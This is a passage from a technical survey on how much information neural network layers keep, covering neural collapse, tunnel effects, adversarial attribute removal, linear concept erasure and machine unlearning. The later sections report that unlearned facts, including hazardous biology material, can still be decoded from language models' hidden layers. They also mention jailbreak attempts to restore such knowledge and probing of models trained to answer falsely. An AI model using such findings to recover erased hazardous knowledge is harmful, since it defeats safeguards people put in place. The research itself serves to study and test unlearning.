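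| Layer | Cat | Dog | C | Cat or dog, accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | (1, 0.316) | (1, −0.316) | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 3 | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 0.01 | 84% |
| 4 | (1, 0.032) | (1, −0.032) | 0.001 | 62% |
| 5 | (1, 0.01) | (1, −0.01) | 0.0001 | 54% |

The last column shows the best possible accuracy after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every activation. A probe that separates animals from vehicles would stay at nearly 100% at every layer. Without noise, a linear probe could separate cats from dogs perfectly at all five layers, so the network has shrunk the feature without erasing it.

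### Why compression builds up with depth

Wang and colleagues explain this pattern for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinearity in between. Their network has L layers and learns K classes from n examples each, by minimising squared error. They assume that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights and spreads the work evenly over the layers. Each layer then amplifies about K directions, the ones that distinguish the classes, by a factor of roughly n^(1/2L). It multiplies nearly all the other directions by a small number ε. Variance grows with the square of these factors, so when n is large,

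C at layer l + 1 ≈ (ε² / n^(1/L)) × C at layer l

With six layers, 100 examples per class and ε = 0.3, the factor is 0.09 / 2.15 ≈ 0.042, so each layer makes the classes about 24 times more compact relative to the distances between them.

In the special case where Wang and colleagues can prove their assumptions about the weights, ε is the scale of the initial weights. In the untrained network, every direction shrinks equally, so C stays the same from layer to layer. Training amplifies the directions that matter for the label and leaves most of the others at their initial scale. Within-class differences can therefore shrink relative to differences between classes even though training doesn't directly suppress them.

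The proof also requires training examples that are nearly perpendicular and have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, which rules out most real datasets. A linear network cannot make classes linearly decodable unless they already were in the input, so it can only model the later layers, after earlier ones have separated the classes. To test whether it does, Wang and colleagues replaced the last five layers of an eight-layer ReLU network with linear ones. In both versions, linear probes on early layers fitted the training images almost perfectly, and the representations then varied along fewer and fewer directions. Other researchers had already seen a similar ratio fall geometrically in nonlinear networks, but had no theory to explain it.

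If compression accumulates like this, the last layers should be the worst to reuse for another task. Engineers who pretrain networks for reuse often add a few extra layers before the output and discard them after pretraining. According to Wang and colleagues, this helps because the discarded layers are the most compressed.

### Fine differences can survive

Real networks only approach collapse, and the small differences that remain can still carry information. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with coarser labels, so that different kinds of object shared a label. The representations of each label appeared to have collapsed, but they still had a clear fine-grained structure that reflected differences between the images.

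This corresponds to the middle rows of the cat-and-dog table, where C is tiny but a probe can still find the difference.

Yang and colleagues found this structure in ResNets and DenseNets, which have skip connections, but not in VGG networks, which have none. Its strength also depended on the learning rate and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The labels alone therefore do not determine how much within-class information survives. Skip connections might help preserve this information, because they would give small differences an easy route past each layer, but three families of architecture are too few to show that they do.

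### Layers that compress without improving accuracy

VGG networks also provide the clearest example of later layers that seem to do little except compress. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear probe for the class at each layer. By layer 7 of 19, the probe had reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to layer 7 the *extractor* and the rest the *tunnel*.

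| Network | Training data | Layer where the probe reaches 95% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 29 |

Inside VGG-19's tunnel, each class contracted towards its centre and the centres moved apart. The *numerical rank* of the representation, roughly the number of directions along which it varies, fell to about ten, the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues counted a direction only if its variance was more than a thousandth of the largest. By that rule, the direction that separates cats from dogs in the earlier example would no longer count at layer 5, although it still separates them perfectly without noise. A rank of ten therefore means that the other directions have become small, but they may still carry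 information.

To test whether the compression matters, Masarczyk and colleagues fitted new probes to the network trained on CIFAR-10, this time for ten CIFAR-100 classes it had never seen. Accuracy on these classes usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined along with the rank. The later layers had lost features that distinguish the new classes while keeping those that distinguish the old ones. They also trained networks on different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and probed them for the CIFAR-10 classes. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, and their probe accuracy began to decline at an earlier layer.

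The timing differs from that of neural collapse. In VGG-19's deeper layers, the rank dropped to nearly the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there. The rank fell too early for overlong training to be the cause, so stopping training sooner would not prevent it.

It is less clear whether the tunnel does anything useful. Its weights change little during training, but resetting them to their initial values greatly reduced the network's accuracy. But Masarczyk and colleagues could train shorter VGG networks from scratch to about the same accuracy, as long as they had at least as many layers as the extractor. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but left the extractor at four layers. The network apparently uses as many layers as the task needs, and the rest have to pass the result on without degrading it.

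### When do tunnels form?

All of these experiments used 32-by-32-pixel images and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect holds more widely. They trained 64 networks, 52 of them on 100 classes from ImageNet and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They fitted 8,604 linear probes for each network's own classes and for eight other datasets, including ones of flowers, birds and aircraft.

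They also changed the definition of a tunnel. In one of their networks, probes for new classes got worse from layer 9, while accuracy on the original classes did not reach 95% of its final value until layer 14. The original definition would have missed the first five layers of decline. Harun and colleagues therefore measure the share of accuracy on new data that survives to the penultimate layer:

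r = 100% × (probe accuracy at the penultimate layer) / (probe accuracy at the best layer)

If a probe for bird species is 60% accurate at its best layer and 45% accurate at the penultimate layer, r is 75%. Averaged over the eight datasets, the 64 networks divided as follows:

| Accuracy retained (r) | Tunnel | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | Negligible | 4 |
| 90–95% | Weak | 8 |
| 80–90% | Medium | 13 |
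| Below 80% | Strong | 39 |

Harun and colleagues deliberately included many networks trained under conditions that favour tunnels, so these numbers do not show how common tunnels are in practice. Comparisons between conditions are more informative. Augmenting the training images with random crops and flips raised the average r from 64% to 78%. Shortening a VGG-type network from 17 layers to 11 raised it from 69% to 89%. Removing the pooling from the first two of the network's five stages raised it from 65% to 84%, so part of the loss depends on how quickly the architecture shrinks the image.

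The number of classes mattered most. Harun and colleagues trained an 11-layer network on 10,000 images divided into 10, 50 or 100 classes, and the tunnel became much weaker as the number of classes rose. Since the architecture and the amount of data stayed the same, this is good evidence that training contributes to the loss. It also fits with neural collapse, because a network must keep more directions to tell 100 classes apart than to tell 10 apart, and is then more likely to keep some that are useful for birds or aircraft. Adding more images per class had little effect. Higher resolution helped, but by this measure the improvement was small from 32 to 224 pixels and undetectable from 32 to 64.

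Finally, they tested eight widely used models pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Two were ResNet-50s, two were ConvNeXts (a newer kind of convolutional network) and four were vision transformers. Only the ResNet-50s had a tunnel, and it was weak. This fits the rest of the study, since ImageNet-1K models are trained with many classes, large images and heavy augmentation, but it does not show which of the three is responsible for the weak or missing tunnels.

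A network without a tunnel can still lose individual features. Accuracy on a new dataset depends on many features together, so losing one can have little effect on it. For example, the ResNet-50 that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith probed lost shape information at its pooling step, but that loss might barely change average accuracy across datasets of flowers, pets and aircraft.

Experiments on forgetting also gave different results at the larger scale. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They then fitted a new classifier for the first five classes. Its accuracy was 74.4% on the extractor's output and 56.1% when that output first passed through the first task's tunnel. Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and found that the tunnel raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.4% at the lower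 resolution. Swapping the tunnels learned on the two tasks hardly affected accuracy in the first study but greatly reduced it in the second. The later layers seem to learn something specific to the task when there are more classes to separate.

### Reading the label from an earlier layer

New classes are a severe test because the network wasn't trained to recognize them. Later layers can also lose features relevant to the label the network was trained to predict. Retraining the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, can recover a core feature only if the penultimate layer still contains it. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze the network, fitted a linear classifier to each earlier layer using images from the new distribution, and discarded all layers after the best one. The table shows how many percentage points this gained over retraining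 the last layer.

| Test data | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, with colour no longer predicting the label | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with blur, snow and other corruptions | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 with the same corruptions | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA, faces with several spurious features (worst group) | +6.3 | not tested |

For the coloured digits, the label indicates whether the digit is 5 or more. Some training labels are wrong, and colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. The ResNet's middle layers evidently contained much more usable information about the digit than the penultimate layer did.

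These figures are somewhat too high because Uselis and Oh used the test images to choose the best layer. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true value, and the last layer's score was not selected this way. When they chose the layer without the test images, the gain on MultiCelebA was 5.1 points with a fifth of the available data and 3.2 points with all of it. On Waterbirds, the gain with all the data was only 0.1 points, so the penultimate layer there had lost almost nothing that a probe with balanced data could use.

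In a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a linear probe was 75.7% accurate two layers before the penultimate layer and 70.3% accurate at the penultimate layer. A probe with 512 hidden units reached only 71.0% at the penultimate layer, so the loss is probably not due to the network re-encoding the information in a nonlinear form. Earlier layers are also larger, which could give their probes an advantage, but reducing every layer to 512 inputs only narrowed the gap from 5.4 points to 4.7.

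The differences were larger when Uselis and Oh fitted the classifiers to the original, biased training images. A classifier could then do well by relying on the spurious feature. They used images from the new distribution only to choose the layer and settings.

| Task | Last layer refitted, worst group | Best earlier layer, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| Blond hair or not | 56.0% | 82.0% |
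| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layers may have memorised the rare training images, such as waterbirds on land. Neural collapse makes this plausible. If the network has already moved these images next to the rest of their class, a classifier fitted to the penultimate layer makes few mistakes on them, so fitting it does little to favour features of the bird. At an earlier layer, these images are still separate from the rest of their class, so the classifier has to use features that waterbirds on land and on water share.

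As further evidence, they report that new images from rare groups lie unusually far from the training images of the same group in the penultimate layer, and less so in earlier layers. But their score divides this distance by the distance between the training images themselves. Collapse brings the training images closer together, so the score would rise even if the new images had not moved.

Some of these gains come from reading the activations before pooling rather than from skipping a trained layer. In Uselis and Oh's numbering, layer 8 of a ResNet is the pooling step, and layer 7 is the last stage before it. On Waterbirds, the classifier fitted to biased data scored 86.7% at layer 7 and 79.4% at layer 8, so avoiding pooling accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, most of the loss occurred in a trained stage. Accuracy fell from 75.3% at layer 6 to 70.4%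 at layer 7, and then only to 69.9% after pooling. For hair colour, a classifier on layer 5, the second of the four residual stages, already reached 80.6%.

### Does reliance on the background grow with depth?

If later layers favour spurious features, changing the background should harm classification more at those layers. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, tested this with sound. They mixed recordings of events, such as a dog barking, with unrelated background sounds 8 decibels quieter. A classifier receives a few labelled examples of classes that the network never saw in training, then has to classify further recordings. Each class keeps its own backgrounds in matched tests, while in mismatched tests the backgrounds change and may come from other classes.

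The table shows how many points of accuracy four classifiers lost in the mismatched tests, with five examples per class, when they used features from successive blocks of a 12-layer ResNet. The last column comes from the benchmark's main results, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Classifier | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Final representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class average | 6.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
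| Linear | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Linear, comparing only directions | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| Matching local parts of the recording | 5.8 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Abu Ayoub and colleagues conclude that the network encodes spurious backgrounds from the first block on and that the effect grows with depth. The first conclusion is well supported. As for the second, the effect jumps at the final representation in three of the four classifiers but doesn't rise steadily before that, and in the fourth it ends about where it began.

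Accuracy also rises with depth, so later layers have more accuracy to lose. The nearest-average classifier scored 47.2% in matched tests at block 1 and 79.3% at the end. In mismatched tests, it lost 14% of its matched accuracy at block 1, 12% at block 2, 10% at block 3 and 13% at the end. Its accuracy in mismatched tests still rose from 40.6% to 68.9%, so the later layers made the event much easier to recognise even with the wrong background.

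The size of the gap also depends on how the classifier uses the representation. In a smaller, four-layer network, adding a background shortened the representation vector, in one case from an average length of 83 to 59, but hardly changed its direction. A classifier that measures distances can misclassify the sound because of this change in length. The benchmark therefore shows that late representations can be fragile, but not that they have lost information about the sound event.

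### How much of the loss is due to learning?

The reconstruction tests in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, from October 2026, help to separate the effect of learning from that of the architecture. For each convolutional layer, the part of the result that the study attributes to learning is

R² with trained weights − R² with random weights

Averaged over layers, this difference was negative in 10 of 13 networks, so trained layers usually kept slightly less of their input than random ones. It ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the differences were small, and four of the 13 averages, including ResNet-50's −0.003, had a magnitude below about 0.01, which the study treats as too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder.

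A small average effect can result from larger effects that cancel out. In ResNet-50, giving random layers the trained singular vectors raised R² by 0.035. Giving them the trained singular values lowered it by 0.021, and matching the trained layers' share of zero activations lowered it by 0.022.

The number of channels and the variety of the input matter much more. The study combines them in a ratio called *effective compression*, which is the number of directions that account for 98% of the variance in the input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Four ResNet-50 layers of identical shape, each turning 1,152 numbers into 128, show how closely it tracks the loss:

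| Effective compression | Variance recovered (R²) |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.38 |

Each score measures the loss at a single layer, not the cumulative loss, so this result doesn't show that learning has little to do with the loss. The random layer gets its input from earlier layers that still have their trained weights, so their effects are present on both sides of the comparison. If one of those layers erased the difference between cats and dogs, every later layer could still reproduce its own input perfectly and score an R² of 1.

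The measure also gives most weight to directions with high variance. At layer 4 of the cat-and-dog example, the second number accounts for about 0.1% of the variance. If the next layer erased it completely, the score would still be 0.999.

In the networks trained on CIFAR, decoding depended heavily on the layer's input. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the decoder recovered 98% of the variance after training on CIFAR-10 but only 75% after training on CIFAR-100. In ResNet-18 the figures were 93% and 49%. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two datasets was almost the same when the layer being tested had random weights, so it must come mainly from the inputs. Masarczyk and colleagues' results suggest that by the time photographs reach the last layers of a network trained on ten classes, their representations vary along only about ten directions, which even a random layer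 can pass on. Such a layer loses almost nothing of its input, because earlier layers have already compressed most of the differences between photographs of the same class.

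## Does training a network to remove a feature erase it?

Some training methods are meant to make a feature unreadable. An engineer might want a hiring classifier that cannot use gender, or a network trained on drawings that also works on photographs. These methods usually make the feature harder to decode without erasing it. Similarly, when engineers try to make a trained network forget a class or a fact, it often disappears from the output but can still be decoded from the hidden layers with probes.

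### Training against a second classifier

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, wanted classifiers that would work on inputs from a new source for which they had no labels. They started from a theorem that bounds the error on the new source by the sum of the error on the old source, a distance between the two sources, and terms for the sample size and for how well any single classifier could handle both. They estimated the distance as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the sources apart. If that classifier does no better than chance, ε is 0.5 and the distance is zero. A representation that doesn't reveal the source should therefore transfer better, as long as it still predicts the label and one classifier can work for both sources.

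Their network has three parts. The feature layers, with weights θ_f, produce a representation. A label classifier with weights θ_y reads the label from it, and a second classifier, the *adversary*, with weights θ_d, tries to read the source from it. If L_y and L_d are the losses of the two classifiers, the objective is

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

Training adjusts the weights of the feature layers and the label classifier to make E small, and the weights of the adversary to make E large by reducing the adversary's own loss. The feature layers therefore learn to lower the label classifier's loss and raise the adversary's, and λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts. Ganin and colleagues insert a *gradient reversal layer* in front of the adversary. It passes activations forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradients passing back, so ordinary training software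 can train the whole network.

A small demonstration used two interlocking crescents of labelled points as the old source and the same crescents, unlabelled and rotated by 35 degrees, as the new source. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units misclassified some of the rotated points, but the adversarially trained network classified them all correctly. When the goal is fairness or privacy, the adversary predicts a protected attribute, such as gender, instead of the source.

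### A fresh probe finds what the adversary missed

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether this kind of training removes the attribute. They trained networks to predict either the sentiment of a Twitter message or whether it had mentioned another user. The sentiment labels came from emojis, which the researchers deleted from the messages. The protected attributes were the writer's gender, age and race, with dialect as a proxy for race. Each attribute had two values, equally common for each task label, so guessing the attribute would be right 50% of the time.

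During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier on the same messages, with the same architecture as the adversary.

| Task | Attribute | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
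| Mention of another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the adversary itself scored 49.0%. The test set had about 10,000 messages, which gives a standard error of about half a point, so 56.0% is far too high to be luck. Adversarial training removed more than half of the above-chance accuracy in that row, but only about a sixth for gender.

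The network had not hidden the attribute even in the messages it trained on. New classifiers trained on 90% of those messages and tested on the other 10% still scored between 58% and 64%. On messages that had played no part in the adversarial training, the new classifier did better than before, scoring 59.7% for race in the sentiment task.

Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, larger values of λ, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed all the information.

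### Why a failed adversary does not prove erasure

If the adversary were always the best classifier in some family V, its loss would be H_V(Z|h), where Z is the protected attribute and h is the representation. Maximizing that loss would reduce the usable information about Z to zero, but only for classifiers in V. In practice, the adversary is a single classifier updated in small steps while the representation keeps changing, so its loss can be high even when another classifier in V would predict Z better.

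As an extreme case, suppose the attribute is 1 or −1 and the representation is a single number equal to it. An adversary that reads the sign is always right. The feature layers can raise its loss by reversing the sign of the representation, which makes the adversary always wrong. Once the adversary has adapted, the feature layers can reverse the sign again. The adversary's accuracy could average 50% over this cycle, yet anyone who froze the network at any moment could decode the attribute perfectly. This is possible because the objective rewards the feature layers for making the adversary wrong, and a classifier needs information about the attribute to be reliably wrong, just as it does to be reliably right. Elazar and Goldberg therefore treat accuracy below 50% as a leak too.

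They did not establish whether a milder version of this caused their results. They tried resetting the adversary at intervals and letting it train alone for a while before it influenced the network. Neither change improved on the other methods, so the adversary lagging behind the representation may not fully explain the results. In general, once a network has trained against a probe, that probe's failure is weak evidence of what the representation contains.

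The adversary also takes input from only one layer. Its gradients change the earlier layers as well, but the objective doesn't require those layers to remove the attribute. They may still encode it fully if a later layer removes it before the adversary's input.

### Erasing a feature with a projection

Linear erasure removes a feature by deleting the directions that linear probes use, rather than by adversarial training. One such method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Null It Out* and tested it on word vectors. They took the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women, and ran 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%.

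A different nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than guessing on the same vectors. Someone who had tried only that classifier might have concluded that the vectors no longer encoded gender.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a feature is linearly erased, meaning that no linear probe can beat a constant prediction under any convex loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the feature. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss on the inputs that share a feature value is at least its loss at their average representation. If that average is the same for every value, then always predicting the probe's output at that point does at least as well as the probe itself.

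For a feature with two values, mean projection makes the averages equal by deleting a single direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single such projection protected gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, with less disturbance to the rest of the space. LEACE makes the smallest possible change:

r(h) = h − S⁻¹PS(h − h̄)

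Here h̄ is the average representation. S rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the feature, and S⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. (If some directions never vary, S⁻¹ is a pseudo-inverse.)

The rescaling matters when activations are correlated. Suppose z and x₁ are independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a second activation is x₂ = x₁ + z. Setting x₂ to zero removes z, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces x₂ with x₁, the part of x₂ that is independent of z. This also removes all information about z, but the average squared change is only 1.

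### What the guarantee leaves out

In that example nothing about z remains, but this is not true in general. Consider a layer with two activations, p and q, and a feature a, with four equally common inputs:

| a | (p, q) | After erasure | q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 0 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | 9 |
| 1 | (1, −3) | (0, −3) | 9 |

Before erasure, the sign of p determines the value of a. The averages for the two values of a are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so mean projection and LEACE both set p to zero. Both averages are then (0, 0), and a linear probe trained in the usual way outputs 50% for every input. But a threshold on q² still recovers the value of a perfectly, because q's distance from zero encodes it, just as distance from zero encoded country in the small text classifier.

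The next layer of the network could use this information too. Two ReLU units can compute max(0, q) and max(0, −q), whose sum is 1 when a = 0 and 3 when a = 1, so a is linearly decodable again one layer later. The edit doesn't change earlier layers, so they still contain p.

The guarantee covers only average loss, so other scores can still beat chance. In the example, the rule "a = 1 if q is above 2" gets three of the four inputs right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. Suppose an activation is always 0 when the feature is absent. When the feature is present, the activation is 1 two thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. The average activation is 0 in both cases, but the AUC is 0.67.

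A feature that can't be decoded across the whole dataset may also still be decodable within a subgroup. Suppose an activation is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with all four groups the same size. The averages for men and women are both 0, and no linear probe trained on everyone can predict gender better than chance. Among nurses alone, though, gender can be predicted perfectly from the activation. Ravfogel and colleagues warn of this problem and partly address it by fitting each probe within one randomly chosen profession.

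Something like this may explain a result in *LEACE*. After the method removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, the gap between a profession classifier's accuracy for women and for men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, although gender was still linearly erased.

The same paper proposes *concept scrubbing* to stop later layers from restoring a feature. This method fits an eraser to the first layer, passes the edited activations to the next layer, fits another eraser there, and repeats this through the last layer. The researchers used it to remove part-of-speech information from several language models, then measured the models' loss at predicting text, in bits per byte.

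| Model | No change | Random directions removed | Parts of speech removed | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Both models got much worse, which suggests that they rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. But the scrubbed Pythia model predicted text worse than a rule that ignores context, so the edits probably disrupted more than the intended feature. Scrubbing also doesn't rule out nonlinear copies of the feature. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained under such constraints would learn to encode the feature nonlinearly. It conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear decoder without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

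### Fine-tuning often adds a thin layer of change

Most attempts to remove an ability from a large model use further training, without an adversary or a projection. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what this does inside small transformers. They trained the models to count how often a given letter, such as *a*, appears in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count only *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared one more time than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

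The fine-tuned models stopped counting *a* correctly in their output, but linear probes on each block could usually still decode the number of *a*'s, with much the same pattern across blocks as before fine-tuning. Probe accuracy fell in one condition, when *b* had been rare in the original training and the fine-tuning used the higher of two learning rates. When the learning rate was low, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old ability and weakened the new one. Jain and colleagues call such a small, removable change a *wrapper*.

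The researchers repeated the test with models that write short children's stories. They trained the models to include plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop, using three procedures and two learning rates. For comparison, they trained another model that never saw a twist. At the lower learning rate, none of the procedures meaningfully reduced what probes could decode about twists, and at the higher rate the reduction was still modest.

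They then trained all the models to write twists. Some had never fully stopped writing them, so the fairest comparison is between the model trained without twists and the two fine-tuned models that started at the same rate, 12% of stories. After 30 steps, 56% and 44% of the fine-tuned models' stories had twists, against 31% for the model trained without them. The fine-tuned models relearned faster, so they had kept something useful. The difference had disappeared after 3,000 steps, so relearning is evidence of retained knowledge only when it is faster than learning from scratch.

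### Unlearned classes in image classifiers

*Machine unlearning* aims to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the whole network. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), Gao, Unal and colleagues tried several methods of making networks forget one class of photographs. They then fitted linear probes to the last hidden layer, using examples of every class. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class.

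| Network | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Fine-tuned with random labels for the class | 0% | 92.5% | 0% | 79.0% |
| SCRUB (unlearning by distillation) | 0% | 74.8% | 0.2% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ (raises the loss on the class) | 0% | 67.1% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 85.2% |

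After unlearning with random labels, the network never predicts the forgotten class, but a probe recovers it almost as well as before. Gao and colleagues conclude that many unlearning methods mainly break the match between the representation and the output weights. In a network close to neural collapse, the output weights for each class point towards that class's average representation. After unlearning, this remained true for the other classes but not for the forgotten one. They prove that changing only the last layer of a fully collapsed network can make accuracy on one class negligible while preserving accuracy on the rest. Existing methods restricted to the last layer also gave results comparable to the full methods. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) suggests the same explanation for unlearned networks whose representations still closely resembled the original network's.

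In the last row, however, a probe identified the class 77.4% of the time in a network that had never been trained on it, because features learned from other classes also help to recognise this one. A probe can therefore score above chance even after successful forgetting. On CIFAR-10, the probe scored about 15 points higher on the random-label network than on the retrained one, which is good evidence that some information about the class remained, while it scored slightly lower on SCRUB and NegGrad+. On CIFAR-100, the retrained network scored higher than all the others, so probe accuracy gives no evidence there that any unlearned network retained information about the class.

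Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 without one class as a standard for unlearning. They used CKA to compare these networks' representations of the missing class with those of other networks. A further retrained network scored 0.80, and the original network 0.58. SCRUB scored 0.52, so by this measure unlearning had moved the network slightly further from the retrained ones. *POUR* (2025), a method designed to remove the class from the representation itself, scored 0.63. However, a low score does not necessarily mean that a network retains information about the class. The Amnesiac method scored only 0.09, far below the original, which suggests that it had scrambled the representation of the class.

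### Unlearned facts, layer by layer

Language models show a similar gap between output and hidden layers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) begin by showing why it can arise. The last layer turns a representation R into a score for every possible next word, and the model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If moving R along some direction adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities do not change, so information stored along that direction can be fully present in R without affecting the output. Their theorem extends this to directions that change the output slightly. It proves that the gap is possible, but an experiment is needed to show that unlearning causes it.

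Researchers trained three models with between one and seven billion parameters to unlearn facts about invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology. At each layer, they trained a decoder to write out the answers from the hidden states, using 80% of the material the model was supposed to forget, and tested it on the other 20%. On one question whose correct answer was 2005, three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders three layers before the end produced 2005. On the news articles, the models' outputs reproduced almost none of the original wording, while decoders at many layers recovered a significant amount of it.

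How much information could be recovered depended on the probe. One method, RMU, pushes the hidden states for unwanted material away from their usual values. It seemed successful when earlier researchers tested it with linear probes on multiple-choice questions, but decoders that wrote free text recovered much more. Choosing among four options and producing an answer are different tasks, so a model that fails at one may still have the information needed for the other.

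Reisizadeh and colleagues mainly compare these decoders with the model's own output. A model that never saw the material would be a better baseline, as the retrained image classifiers show. A decoder trained on most of the questions about an author or event may guess the answers to some of the others, although it would rarely guess an exact year.

Their proposed remedy, PARS, adds adversaries at several layers during unlearning, much as Ganin and colleagues did at one layer. It made relearning harder, but did not erase the facts. After a little further training on the forgotten news articles, the score for reproducing their wording was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for the method designed to resist relearning and 56.3 for the original model. (The paper reports a 61% reduction relative to that method, but these figures give 35%.) When the researchers drew 64 answers to each question, the leakage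 score was still 80.6, compared with 96.4 before unlearning.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that prompts, jailbreaks, examples in the input and lower numerical precision all failed to bring back what one six-billion-parameter model had unlearned. The paper still classes this forgetting as reversible, because methods that update the weights can restore the knowledge.

How much the hidden layers change seems to depend on where the unlearning acts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared representations of the same text before and after unlearning in five languages. They stayed nearly identical through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) chose which layers to change. Unlearning at layer 30 left the facts recoverable inside the model, and unlearning at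 layer 2 damaged its representations of other languages. Unlearning at layers 9 and 16 cut recall of the facts from the hidden states to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi. That test used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier activations without training a probe. The output layer can therefore no longer decode the facts there, but a probe trained on those layers might still recover them.

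## Do large pretrained models hold more in their middle layers than at the end?

In language models trained to predict the next word, the middle layers usually work better for other tasks than the last layer does. In vision models the best layer depends on the task, and the last layer tends to be best when the task resembles the one the model was trained on. But a better score in a middle layer does not prove that the last layer has lost information. In models trained to give false answers, probes could still read the true answers from the last layer.

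### Predicting the next word is classification

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Like an image classifier, it computes a score for each class with a linear readout of the last layer, but its classes are the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The last layer affects the output only through these scores, so we might expect it to represent features poorly if they do little to help predict the next token.

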